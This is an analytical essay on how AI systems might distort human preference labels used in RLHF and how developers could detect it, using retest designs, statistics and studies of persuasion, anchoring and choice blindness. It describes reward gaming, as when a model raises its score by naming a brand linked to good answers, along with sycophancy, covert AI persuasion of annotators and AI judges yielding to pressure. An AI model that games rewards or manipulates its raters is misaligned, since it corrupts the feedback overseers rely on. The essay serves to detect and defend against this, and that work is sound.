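Annotators can be honest, careful and consistent and still teach a model something nobody wanted. A label records which answer won but not why, so training can also reinforce a feature that often accompanies good answers. Suppose Ruth judges 100 pairs of answers about headaches and always picks the clearer answer in each pair. Some of the answers also recommend a particular brand of bottled water, but she ignores these recommendations.

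| Which answer names the brand | Pairs | Wins for the answer naming the brand |
|---|---|---|
| Only the clearer one | 60 | 60 |
| Only the less clear one | 10 | 0 |
| Both or neither | 30 | Not applicable |

In the 70 pairs where only one answer names the brand, that answer wins 60 times, or 86 per cent. A reward model that couldn't detect clarity would therefore score the answer naming the brand about 1.8 higher (the natural logarithm of 60/10). One that measured clarity perfectly would give the brand no credit, because clarity explains every choice. A real reward model probably falls between the two. The language model can then raise its score by naming the brand more often, which is easier than writing more clearly.

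The bias comes from the set of answers, which the model wrote. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports that RLHF can amplify many kinds of bias this way when a model's biased answers are also its better ones.

AI judges can also reward features that usually accompany quality. In *Tampered ML* (2026), leading models compared pairs of machine learning research proposals that differed by one deliberate flaw. The models missed many flaws and favoured specific, transparent and conventional proposals even when those features contained the flaw.

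A model can also skew a comparison by leaving out a kind of answer. If it never writes an answer that is both brief and cautious, Ruth can't show that she would have preferred one.

None of the four checks should detect a skewed set, because they all keep the same two answers. Ruth will choose the clearer answer whatever the wording, order or asker, and again on a retest. A tester would have to show her two answers that differ only in the brand to discover that she doesn't care about it.

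### Predictions for the four checks

None of these studies measured how the influence changed annotators' flip rates, so the entries below are inferences, not findings. They assume that independent raters have judged the versions equivalent.

| Influence | Reworded question | Swapped order | Different asker | Identical retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing wrong answers | No change | No change | No change | More flips only while the answers seem about equally good |
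| Answers adapted to susceptible people | Little change | Little change | Possible change in people attached to the chatbot | Little change |
| Suggested labels that stay on the screen | Possibly fewer flips | Change only if the highlight doesn't move with the answer | Possible change if the suggestion seems to come from someone else | Possibly fewer flips |
| Agreement with the user or annotator | Possible change if the wording brings accuracy to mind | No change | Possible change if the annotator is being kind, none if she shares the belief | No change |
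| A skewed set of answers | No change | No change | No change | No change |

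## Designing a test that separates influence from ordinary instability

Most of the influences just described would probably not change flip rates, but some could make judgments depend more on the wording or the asker. To find out whether this has happened, a developer needs to know how often annotators change their answers when the wording and the asker stay the same, and how often similar annotators who have not used the AI system change theirs.

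### Items and versions

Suppose a developer suspects that an assistant has changed how annotators judge health advice. The tester chooses comparisons like the headache one, some clear and some close, and gives every annotator the same set. The set should also include a few comparisons that the assistant is unlikely to have affected, such as pairs of equally long answers if the assistant constantly praises brevity. A rise in flips on every kind of comparison would suggest a more general cause, such as fatigue.

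Next, the tester writes a second wording of the instruction (B), and independent raters confirm that it is equivalent to the original (A) before any annotator sees it. Annotators judge every comparison twice, in separate sessions. For each annotator, a computer randomly assigns each comparison to one of four sequences: A then A, B then B, A then B, or B then A. The AA and BB sequences are identical retests. Using both AB and BA prevents a general drift in opinion between the sessions from looking like an effect of wording.

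For each comparison, the tester should randomize the answer order and the asker in the first session and keep both the same in the second. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reversed the order of the answers whenever it repeated a pair, so its results can't separate order effects from retest noise. To test the effect of order or asker, the tester can reuse the four sequences, with A and B standing for two orders or two askers. Three independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 14 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive when there is no effect. A stricter threshold for each test solves this but requires about a third more data.

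The same study included some pairs of identical answers to check that people noticed they were identical. In a task where Ruth has to pick a winner, such pairs would also show whether she favours one side of the screen.

The tester should decide how to analyze the data before collecting it. Bellibatlu and colleagues did this for their main measure, but they set some thresholds after the first results came in, and they label the affected analyses accordingly.

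### The time between sessions

A retest measures instability only if Ruth judges the answers again instead of remembering what she chose. In *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020) asked people to reproduce an answer they had given about 20 minutes and 127 questions earlier. Sixty per cent succeeded, and the researchers estimated that 17 per cent of them did so from memory. The others may have held the same opinion or guessed correctly. A one-minute task of judging whether sentences were grammatical, designed to interfere with memory, made no difference. The minimum of 20 intervening items that Ghafouri and colleagues suggest may therefore be too low.

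Memory matters much less after several months. In *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) asked 3,809 members of a German survey panel about answers from four months earlier. Those who said they remembered an answer reproduced it 34 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those who said they didn't. A two-week gap may be too short, because in an older study they cite, about 40 per cent of people could still repeat their answers after two weeks.

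Waiting longer before a retest gives people more time to change their minds. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) cites two studies in which annotators became less consistent as the interval grew. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) says there is no agreed interval, partly because researchers rarely run retests. Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers reporting a retest in an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology.

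An interval of about a month seems a reasonable compromise. It should be the same for all four sequences, or a difference in timing could be mistaken for an effect of wording. Any remaining memory of earlier choices will tend to hide the effect. If Ruth repeats her earlier choice from memory on one comparison in five, whatever the wording, all her flip rates shrink by a fifth, and so do the differences between them.

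The tester also shouldn't ask Ruth, between the sessions, to explain her choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between chatbot answers and justify their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page secretly showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed 91 per cent of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. Wu also cites experiments in which such swaps changed people's later choices. Annotators may therefore be unreliable at reporting changes in their own judgments, and asking them to justify one choice could alter the next.

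### Exposed and unexposed groups

Ideally, the tester randomly assigns half the annotators to use the assistant for a month before the first session. If annotators choose whether to use it, the groups may differ in other ways that affect their judgments, such as attitude to AI, which predicted performance in Beck and colleagues' experiment. The 1,554 participants who had not taken the earlier attitude survey performed much like those who had taken it and were more favourable to AI, so even the method of recruitment may matter.

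Most annotators today have used a chatbot, so an "unexposed" group will usually consist of people who have used other assistants. The test will then measure the difference between this assistant's effect and the effect of those other assistants.

### The excess flip rate and the difference between groups

Write F for the flip rate. The AB and BA sequences give the rate for different wordings, and the AA and BB sequences give the rate for the same wording:

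excess flip rate = F(different wording) − F(same wording)

The tester calculates this for each group and subtracts:

difference between groups = excess flip rate (exposed) − excess flip rate (unexposed)

Suppose the results are as follows.

| Group | Same wording | Different wording | Excess flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed | 12% | 17% | 5 points |
| Exposed | 12% | 22% | 10 points |

Only about 5 points of the exposed group's 10-point excess could be an effect of the assistant, and only if the groups were otherwise alike. The other 5 would be normal here, judging by the unexposed group, because people with mixed feelings respond to wording even without an AI's influence.

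If the exposed group's rates were instead 17 and 22 per cent, its excess would also be 5 points and the difference between groups would be zero. The assistant would have made people less steady without making them more sensitive to wording. That could still indicate influence, for example if the assistant had convinced people of wrong answers, so the tester should report retest noise for both groups as well as subtracting it.

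There is a simple formula for how the excess relates to Ruth's choices. Suppose she picks the cautious answer with probability p under wording A and q under wording B, and her answers in the two sessions are independent. Then

F(different wording) = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

F(same wording) = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

excess flip rate = (p − q)²

If p is 0.7 and q is 0.5, she flips 50 per cent of the time when the wording changes and 46 per cent when it doesn't. A 20-point change in her choices therefore raises the flip rate by only 4 points, and a 10-point change raises it by only 1 point, so the flip test is poor at detecting small effects.

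Under the formula, the excess depends on which wording is repeated, so the tester should repeat both. If the tester repeated only A, Ruth's retest noise would be 42 per cent and her excess 8 points. Repeating only B would give retest noise of 50 per cent and no excess.

### Average shifts and McNemar's test

Wording can change many individual answers without changing the average. If rewording moves half the annotators towards the cautious answer and the other half equally far towards the direct one, the average shift is zero, but the excess flip rate is still positive because squaring p − q removes its sign. Something similar may have happened with the two requests in PluriHarms about reverse-engineering an app.

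Ghafouri and colleagues suggest a design in which each annotator sees only one wording and the tester compares the average for each wording. It needs no additional judgments, but it can't detect changes that cancel out when averaged.

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks for an average shift when the same people answer both versions. It ignores everyone who gives the same answer twice. If b pairs change from cautious under wording A to direct under wording B, and c pairs change the other way, the test statistic is

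(b − c)² / (b + c)

A McNemar statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. Suppose 88 of 400 pairs change, a flip rate of 22 per cent. If 58 change towards the direct answer and 30 towards the cautious one, the statistic is 8.9, which is strong evidence that wording B favours the direct answer. The average shift is 7 percentage points (28 out of 400). If 44 pairs change each way, the statistic is zero, although the flip rate is still 22 per cent. A tester who relied on McNemar's test alone would then find no evidence of a wording effect, without having compared the flips with retest noise.

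### A model for repeated annotators

McNemar's test treats every pair of judgments as independent, which is wrong if each annotator supplies 20 of them. A mixed model allows for this by estimating how prone each annotator and each comparison is to flips. One version is

log-odds of a flip = β₀ + β₁ × changed + β₂ × exposed + β₃ × changed × exposed + uᵢ + vⱼ

"Changed" is 1 if the wording differed between sessions and 0 otherwise, and "exposed" is 1 for annotators who used the assistant and 0 otherwise. The terms uᵢ and vⱼ allow annotator i and comparison j to have more or fewer flips than average. β₁ is the effect of rewording on unexposed annotators, β₂ is the difference in retest noise between the groups, and β₃ is the additional effect of rewording on exposed annotators.

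β₃ is on a different scale from the difference in excess flip rates, and the two can disagree. Suppose rewording raises flips from 12 to 17 per cent in the unexposed group and from 20 to 25 per cent in the exposed group. Both excesses are 5 points, but the log-odds rise by 0.41 in the unexposed group and only 0.29 in the exposed group, so β₃ is negative. The tester should convert the model's estimates back into flip rates before comparing the groups.

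### How many judgments the test needs

Suppose unexposed annotators change 17 per cent of their answers when the wording changes, and the developer wants to be able to detect a rise to 22 per cent among exposed annotators. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of that size, with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. The number of independent pairs of judgments needed in each group is

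n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.17 × 0.83 + 0.22 × 0.78) / (0.22 − 0.17)² ≈ 980

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent level and 80 per cent power.

If annotators supply several pairs each, the tester needs more pairs in total, because some annotators flip more often than others. Collecting m pairs from each annotator multiplies the required number of pairs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in flips that lies between annotators. With 20 pairs each and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, and each group needs about 2,850 pairs from 143 annotators.

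All these inputs are assumptions. The 17 per cent is close to the share of large rating changes that Ghafouri and colleagues found between supposedly equivalent prompts, and the 5-point rise is simply an effect a developer might care about. The evidence on ρ is mixed. In a mixed model by Ghafouri and colleagues, differences between annotators accounted for about 11 per cent of the variance in their inconsistency ratio, but the model did not predict flips. Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 people relabel 200 items after two weeks, and their self-agreement varied only from 67.5 to 81.5 per cent. Chance alone would explain about half the variance in these rates, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.005. The tester would then need only about 1,080 pairs per group.

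The calculation also leaves out retest noise. If the tester has to measure this noise and it is 12 per cent in both groups, each group needs about 1,645 independent pairs of judgments with different wordings and another 1,645 with the same wording to detect a 5-point difference in excess flip rates. The multiplier of 2.9 raises each figure to about 4,770, for a total of roughly 38,000 judgments across both groups. That would cost about $19,000 at the 50 cents per judgment that Ghafouri and colleagues use in their example. The true cost may be lower, because generally unsteady people flip more often in both conditions, and some of this cancels out in the subtraction.

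A tester with randomly assigned groups could instead compare how often each group chooses the direct answer. Detecting a rise from 50 to 55 per cent this way takes about 1,560 independent judgments per group, compared with about 6,580 for the flip test. The comparison also works if the influence leaves judgments perfectly stable. The flip test can still show whether the influence depends on wording. It can also detect some changes that the comparison misses, such as an assistant leading some annotators to choose the direct answer only under wording A and others only under wording B.

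### Flagging labels and auditing datasets

A developer may also want to use the check to identify individual labels that an AI has influenced. Suppose AI has influenced 5 per cent of the labels in a dataset, 60 per cent of those change when the wording changes, and 16.7 per cent of the rest change too. In 1,000 labels, the expected numbers are:

| | Influenced | Not influenced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
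| Flagged | 30 | 159 | 189 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 791 | 811 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 189 flagged labels, or 16 per cent, are influenced, so a developer who treated every flag as a sign of influence would usually be wrong. But influenced labels are about three times as common among the flagged labels as in the whole dataset, and the flags could help someone decide which labels to review first.

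The 5 per cent share of influenced labels and the 60 per cent detection rate are assumptions, not based on data. The 16.7 per cent false alarm rate comes from Ghafouri and colleagues' harm ratings and includes any retest noise. The result is sensitive to all three figures. If AI had influenced 20 per cent of the labels, 47 per cent of the flagged ones would be influenced. With 5 per cent influenced, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 3 per cent before half the flags were correct, but even the clearest comparisons in the kidney study had a flip rate of about 11 per cent.

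The 60 per cent figure for how often influenced labels change may well be too high. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), learning that a chatbot had been trying to persuade them to choose sponsored products reduced people's support for those choices by only about 5 percentage points. If influenced labels changed 10 per cent of the time, only 3 per cent of flagged labels would be influenced, and a flagged label would be less likely to be influenced than an unflagged one.

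More repeats would give a better estimate of whether a label is unstable. Yagubyan found that an AI judge needed an average of 11 repeats before its majority verdict had a 95 per cent chance of matching its verdict over 50 repeats. Asking Ruth the same question 11 times, a month apart, isn't practical.

Auditing a whole dataset is more realistic. An audit compares flip rates between groups, so ordinary flips do not bias the result if they are equally common in both. Under the assumptions in the table, the overall flip rate would be 18.9 per cent in the exposed group and 16.7 per cent in the unexposed group. Detecting that 2.2-point difference takes about 4,900 independent pairs per group, so the test designed to find a 5-point rise would probably miss it. A larger audit could detect the difference but would not show which labels were responsible.

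An audit that finds no effect should therefore report the smallest effect it had a good chance of detecting. Bellibatlu and colleagues did this for their AI judges. In 36 of 87 usable results, the estimated effect was smaller than the smallest one they could reliably detect, and they call those results uninformative instead of counting them as evidence of no effect.

### Discarding unstable labels

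In the example above, deleting every label that fails the check would remove 30 influenced labels and 159 others, reducing the influenced share of the dataset from 5 to 2.5 per cent. But if influenced labels changed only 10 per cent of the time, the influenced share would rise to 5.4 per cent, because the filter would remove a smaller proportion of influenced labels than of others.

Filtering also changes the preferences recorded in the dataset for contested questions. Suppose 100 annotators judge the headache comparison. Twenty always choose the cautious answer, ten always choose the direct one, and seventy have mixed feelings and choose each answer half the time.

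| Labels kept | Share choosing the cautious answer | Score gap in the Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| One judgment from everyone | 55% | 0.20 |
| Only annotators who gave the same answer twice | 58% | 0.31 |
| Only the 30 with settled views | 67% | 0.69 |

A reward model trained on the last group would learn a much stronger preference for caution, even though nobody had changed their mind. The developer would also lose a larger share of labels on difficult topics than on easy ones. If annotators change 10 per cent of their answers on clear comparisons and 30 per cent on contested ones, the filter removes three times the share of contested labels.

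Close comparisons may have a large effect on what a reward model learns. When Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on the closest 30 per cent of comparisons, the smaller of two reward models changed its preference on 40 per cent of pairs. Swapping the labels on the clearest 30 per cent changed its preference on 23 per cent. Deleting labels is less drastic than swapping them, but the result suggests that developers shouldn't assume they can safely delete close comparisons.

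Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving unstable labels less weight as an alternative to deleting them:

total loss = sum of (weight of each label × its loss)

This keeps some of the information, but it still moves the results towards people with settled views. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting produces better reward models. They also suggest letting annotators answer "unsure", which would at least record the mixed feelings. For contested comparisons, the developer could collect more judgments under both wordings and train the reward model to reproduce the 55-45 split.

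### Evidence that the test works

No published study appears to have validated a framing test against known AI influence on preference data. The closest is *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026), which gave 120 people a mix of neutral and manipulative AI replies. The manipulative replies appealed to authority, urgency, popularity or moral duty. People's behaviour varied more across reframed versions of a task when the replies used authority or urgency, which is the kind of pattern a framing test would be designed to detect.

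However, the reframing changed things like the AI's apparent expertise and whether there was a deadline, so it altered the manipulation itself. The measure of sensitivity to framing is also hard to interpret. It is

1 − (average change in behaviour / standard deviation of the change)

A lower score is supposed to mean greater stability, but if the spread stays the same, a larger average change lowers the score. The formula also has no term for retest noise. Asif and colleagues report that their system predicted people's behaviour with 86.4 per cent accuracy, which is different from identifying the people the AI had manipulated.

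Wu's experiments provide some support for using an unexposed group. Wu trained reward models on a public preference dataset after randomly swapping a known share of its labels. Swapping 10 per cent of labels reduced the smaller model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a developer watching accuracy would probably not have noticed. McNemar's test reliably detected the damage once Wu had swapped 20 per cent or more, but it needed a clean reference. The unexposed group would provide that reference in a test of AI influence. However, random swaps imitate influence poorly, and Wu was looking for damage to reward models, not flips in people's judgments.

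A proper validation would randomly assign annotators to different kinds of influence. One group might read invented figures about headaches, another might spend a month with an assistant that praises brevity, and a third might see suggested labels. A fourth could read accurate figures, to show how often the test flags honest persuasion, and a fifth would receive no influence. Analysts who didn't know which group was which would then run the test. Comparing their verdicts with the true assignments would give the first real estimates of the test's hit rate and false alarm rate. The researchers would have to tell participants afterwards which figures were false, and keep the influenced labels out of any training data.

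## Influence that leaves judgments stable

An AI could influence Ruth's judgments and still leave her giving the same answer under every wording, order and asker. Her judgments would then pass every framing check, and anyone following the argument for using these checks would wrongly conclude that no AI had influenced them. The predictions for the four checks suggested that several kinds of influence would have this effect, though they were based on reasoning alone. Experiments on prices, political persuasion and swapped choices give some evidence that people can take on an outside influence and then apply it consistently. Other kinds of check might catch some of these cases.

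### Arbitrary prices and sensible rankings

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. Each student said whether they would buy each product for a sum equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. These are the average prices for four of the products:

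| Product | Students with the lowest fifth of numbers | Students with the highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

Students with high social security numbers offered about three times as much for wine as students with low ones, although the numbers have no bearing on its value. Their prices for different products still made sense relative to each other. More than 95 per cent of students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. The group with the lowest numbers offered 36 per cent more for the rare wine than for the average wine, and the group with the highest numbers offered 35 per cent more. Someone who saw only one student's prices would have no reason to suspect that the number had influenced them.

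Ariely and colleagues think people start with a range of acceptable prices, settle on one for whatever reason, and then keep their later answers in line with it. They tested this with an unpleasant noise, because people could hear exactly what they were pricing. They asked some students whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. The students then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. Those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, and those who had considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, and the gap between them did not close over nine rounds.

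In another experiment, students in small groups bid against each other to be paid for listening to the noise. Bids converged within each group, but not between groups that had started from different sums. Annotators who have all used the same assistant could likewise come to agree more closely with each other while staying just as far from everyone else.

The earliest number also had the most effect. Some students considered 10, 50 and then 90 cents for three different noises, and others considered the same sums in reverse. The first group asked for less for the third noise (45 versus 63 cents), even though it had just considered 90 cents and the second group had just considered 10.

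Practice can make a preference more stable. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, found that people's preferences among noises settled fastest when they had to make difficult trade-offs, and that both making choices and repeating them increased stability. An experienced annotator may therefore pass a framing check more easily than a new one, regardless of what shaped their initial preferences.

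These results apply more directly to ratings than to comparisons. If an arbitrary number raised Ruth's scores for both headache answers equally, the gap between them would stay the same, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap. In Ariely and colleagues' experiments, the starting sum changed how much people asked to be paid to hear the noise, but not where they ranked it among annoyances such as missing a bus.

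Arbitrary numbers can affect trade-offs, though. Ariely and colleagues asked 59 people whether they would rather drink a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade or hear the noise. The question specified one minute of noise for half of them and three minutes for the other half. Those asked about one minute would later put up with an average of 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink, and those asked about three minutes would put up with 162. Comparing chatbot answers can require a similar trade-off. If an assistant had asked Ruth whether medical advice should stay under 50 words, she might accept less added length for an extra warning than if it had asked about 300 words. She might then apply that standard however the comparison was worded.

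The size of the anchoring effect is disputed. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List also found a smaller effect than the original study, according to the Nottingham School of Economics. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, reply that those results were entirely consistent with the original ones. Threefold differences are probably unusual. A small effect would still show that consistent answers can have an arbitrary basis, but it would damage a dataset less.

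Asking again within the same session is unlikely to reveal an arbitrary starting point. Asking months later might, but the noise experiments lasted about 25 minutes or less, so they didn't test this. Comparing Ruth with people who never saw the number is more promising.

### Persuasion that fades slowly

A persuaded annotator may have reasons that apply under any wording. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI changed ratings more than elite debaters and professional canvassers did.

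The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it provided. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. People were poor at spotting false claims. A persuader's share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had made things up.

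Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Most of the influence fades, but an annotator can label thousands of comparisons before it does.

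Neither study was designed to test whether persuaded people answer differently when the wording changes, but some may. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, and that an AI instructed to strengthen those views failed to do so. Less confident people might have more mixed feelings, which a framing check could detect.

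All these people knew they were discussing politics with someone. An assistant that slips its opinions into ordinary conversations may have much less effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people used a chatbot for eight weeks. It covertly argued against some users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

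This is the best evidence so far against the fear that everyday use of an assistant will covertly change annotators' minds. It may not extend to judgments about chatbot answers, because an economic policy comes up only occasionally, whereas every answer Ruth gets from an assistant exposes her to the style it tends to use. A shift of 1 percentage point would also be very hard to detect, since finding a rise from 50 to 51 per cent with the usual 80 per cent power takes about 39,000 independent judgments per group.

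Such a small shift would usually do little harm, though training can enlarge it. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 51 to 49 split gives the favoured answer a score 0.04 higher than the other answer's. If the language model originally gave both answers equally often, training with the β of 4 used in the sycophancy example would raise the favoured answer's share to 54 per cent.

### Asking again after the influence stops

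Because persuasion fades, a tester could have annotators stop using the assistant and then ask them again. Suppose the assistant has moved 13 of 100 annotators from the cautious headache answer to the direct one. A month later, 5 of the 13 still prefer the direct answer and the other 8 have gone back to the cautious one.

The excess flip rate would miss this. The 8 annotators change their answers whether or not the wording changes, so they add equally to both flip rates and cancel out when one rate is subtracted from the other. The tester should instead look at the direction of the changes. If ordinary instability moves another 6 annotators each way, 14 people switch to the cautious answer and 6 to the direct one. McNemar's statistic is then 3.2, below the 3.84 needed for significance. With twice as many annotators and the same proportions, it would be 6.4.

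Opinions can also drift for unrelated reasons, so the tester still needs an unexposed group. Fading doesn't show that the original influence was misleading, either. The debaters' and canvassers' effects faded too, and Nadia, the annotator who changed her mind after seeing accurate figures, could also return to her earlier view. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, 1.9 points remained, so some influence may outlast any practical delay.

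### Verified answers and corrections

When a comparison has a known right answer, a developer can check Ruth's judgment against it. A false belief that makes her consistently wrong would then show up as errors, even if her answers are stable. The developer could include a few such comparisons in every batch and see whether exposed annotators make more mistakes than unexposed ones.

For someone like Karl, who believed figures from an invented study, the developer could also correct the false claim and ask again. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. Its 3,996 American participants discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief, and people trusted AI more after it had promoted the theory than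 after it had argued against it. Correcting the claims afterwards reversed the increase in belief.

If Karl switches to the cautious answer once he learns that the study doesn't exist, his earlier choice probably depended on the study. Nadia has no false figures to correct, so this check could distinguish the two of them when a framing check can't. But the developer has to know which claims Karl saw, and Karl might switch only because he thinks the tester wants him to. Developers also lack verified answers for many of the judgments they most need people to make, such as whether an answer is tactful.

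Costello and colleagues also found that instructing the AI to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories. An AI following that instruction could still mislead people with a selection of true facts.

### Choices that people didn't make

People sometimes defend a choice they never made. In the original choice blindness experiments, which Johansson and colleagues published in 2005, people chose between photographs of two faces and then explained their choice. When the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs, people noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. Many gave detailed, confident reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. In a later study of moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

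In experiments that Wu cites, giving people false feedback about which face they had chosen affected their later decisions, and reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. This kind of influence could produce a stable preference, because the person now remembers making the choice and has a reason for it.

Wu's own experiment, in which 50 people missed 91 per cent of swapped chatbot answers, included 200 swaps. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. AI raters sorted the explanations by which answer they described:

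| Explanation | Swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that the answer shown was not the one they had chosen | 18 |
| Described the answer they had originally chosen | 69 |
| Described the answer they had rejected, which was now on the screen | 42 |
| Too vague to tell | 71 |

People who missed a swap didn't always adopt the new choice. In 69 cases, they gave reasons that fitted their original choice and not the text in front of them. Some participants described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, though they hadn't objected to any during the task.

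Wu didn't ask people to judge the comparisons again, under the same wording or a new one, and leaves retesting to future work, so it's unclear whether a retest would expose the swaps. If people who described their original answer went back to it, and those who described the swapped answer kept it, a retest would expose at least 69 of the 182 missed swaps and miss at least 42. But someone can describe the text on a screen without coming to prefer it, so the actual results might differ.

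For ordinary annotation software, a log protects better than a retest. If the software stores Ruth's original click and everything it later showed her, a developer can find any label that changed in between. But the developer can't tell from the log whether an assistant's summary of her reasons altered her next judgment.

AI judges were better at spotting the error, as long as they could reread what they had written. Wu falsely told 15 of them that they had preferred the other answer. Nine accepted this no more than 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six 4 to 33 per cent. When DeepSeek-R1 (2025) had originally given only a verdict, it accepted the false choice 52 per cent of the time, up from 1.5 per cent when it had also given reasons.

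Pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly stated a judge's choice but said the other answer was much better and asked the judge to reconsider, the typical judge switched 91 per cent of the time. A judge's verdict could therefore stay the same under rewording and still depend heavily on what the person asking says they want.

A reward model's accuracy may be a poor indicator that it was trained on swapped labels. When Wu swapped 30 per cent of the labels, the smaller of the two reward models lost only 4.5 percentage points of accuracy. The average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected answers was more sensitive, and had halved by the time 16 per cent of labels were wrong. The larger model's gap halved at 33 per cent.

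However, AI influence may not show up as a shrinking gap. Wu swapped labels at random, so the wrong labels contradicted the right ones and lowered the model's confidence in both. If an assistant had taught annotators to favour brief answers, their labels would agree with each other, and the reward model's confidence could rise.

### A misread criterion

Ghafouri and colleagues warned that an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every consistency check. An assistant could cause this sort of misreading, for example by describing all its shortest answers as helpful.

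Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, simulated something similar. Their expert annotator scores each answer by the formula

score = 1.04 × correctness + 0.46 × coherence + 0.47 × complexity − 0.33 × verbosity

and prefers the answer with the higher score. A second annotator uses the same four ratings but gives them the wrong weights.

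Suppose the cautious headache answer rates 4 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 2 for complexity and 4 for verbosity, and the direct answer rates 3, 4, 1 and 1. The expert prefers the cautious answer, by 5.62 to 5.10. An annotator who thinks "helpful" means brief, and so changes the verbosity weight from −0.33 to −1, prefers the direct answer by 4.43 to 2.94. Neither annotator would change their mind, so both would have a flip rate of zero.

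Min and colleagues look for such labels by measuring how each one affects the reward model's errors. The developer first needs a small set of comparisons with labels it trusts. An influence function then estimates how the model's error on the trusted set would change if one training label counted for slightly more:

influence of a label = −gᵀ H⁻¹ h

Here g measures how the error on the trusted set changes with each of the reward model's parameters, h measures the same for the penalty on the label in question, and H is the curvature of the total training penalty. If fitting the label better would make the model worse on the trusted set, the influence is positive and the label is worth rechecking.

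To test the method, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public data and reversed some labels so that they favoured longer answers or more sycophantic ones. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a reversed label gets a higher influence value than an unaltered one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for other methods that rank labels.

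They then applied the method to the original data, using trusted comparisons that favoured concise answers. People who reviewed the 100 most suspicious labels judged 47 wrong, compared with 13 of 100 labels picked at random. This improvement is useful to a developer deciding what to recheck, although the reviewers considered 38 of the suspicious labels correct and the other 15 ties.

The method depends on the trusted set, which could be as small as 50 comparisons but had to target the right bias and resemble the training data. With trusted comparisons from a different dataset, the AUC for length fell to 0.62. If the experts who label the trusted set use the same assistant as Ruth, they may share her misreading, in which case her labels will look fine. Influence functions trace errors to labels, not to what caused the labels, so they can't show that an AI was responsible.

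A more direct test for differing interpretations would use comparisons in which the possible meanings of a word lead to different choices. A developer could pair a brief, incomplete answer with a longer, complete one, and a warm answer with a more informative one. Several such choices would show whether Ruth takes "helpful" to mean brief, informative or warm. Asking her directly is easier, but Wu's results are a reason to be cautious about relying on people's explanations.

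Some criteria are vague, so people can interpret them differently without being mistaken. In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) gave annotators short descriptions of several kinds of manipulation and asked them to rank three answers by how manipulative they were. Agreement was only 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was low partly because one of the three answers was usually the most manipulative, so annotators would often have agreed on it by chance. But the researchers also think people can reasonably disagree about subtle manipulation.

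### An honest alternative beside the answer

A misleading answer can be hard to recognize without an honest one to compare it with. Eshuijs and colleagues made a small model, Gemma 2 2B (2024), answer more honestly by altering its internal activity, a technique called steering. They then showed AI judges the model's ordinary answer beside the steered one.

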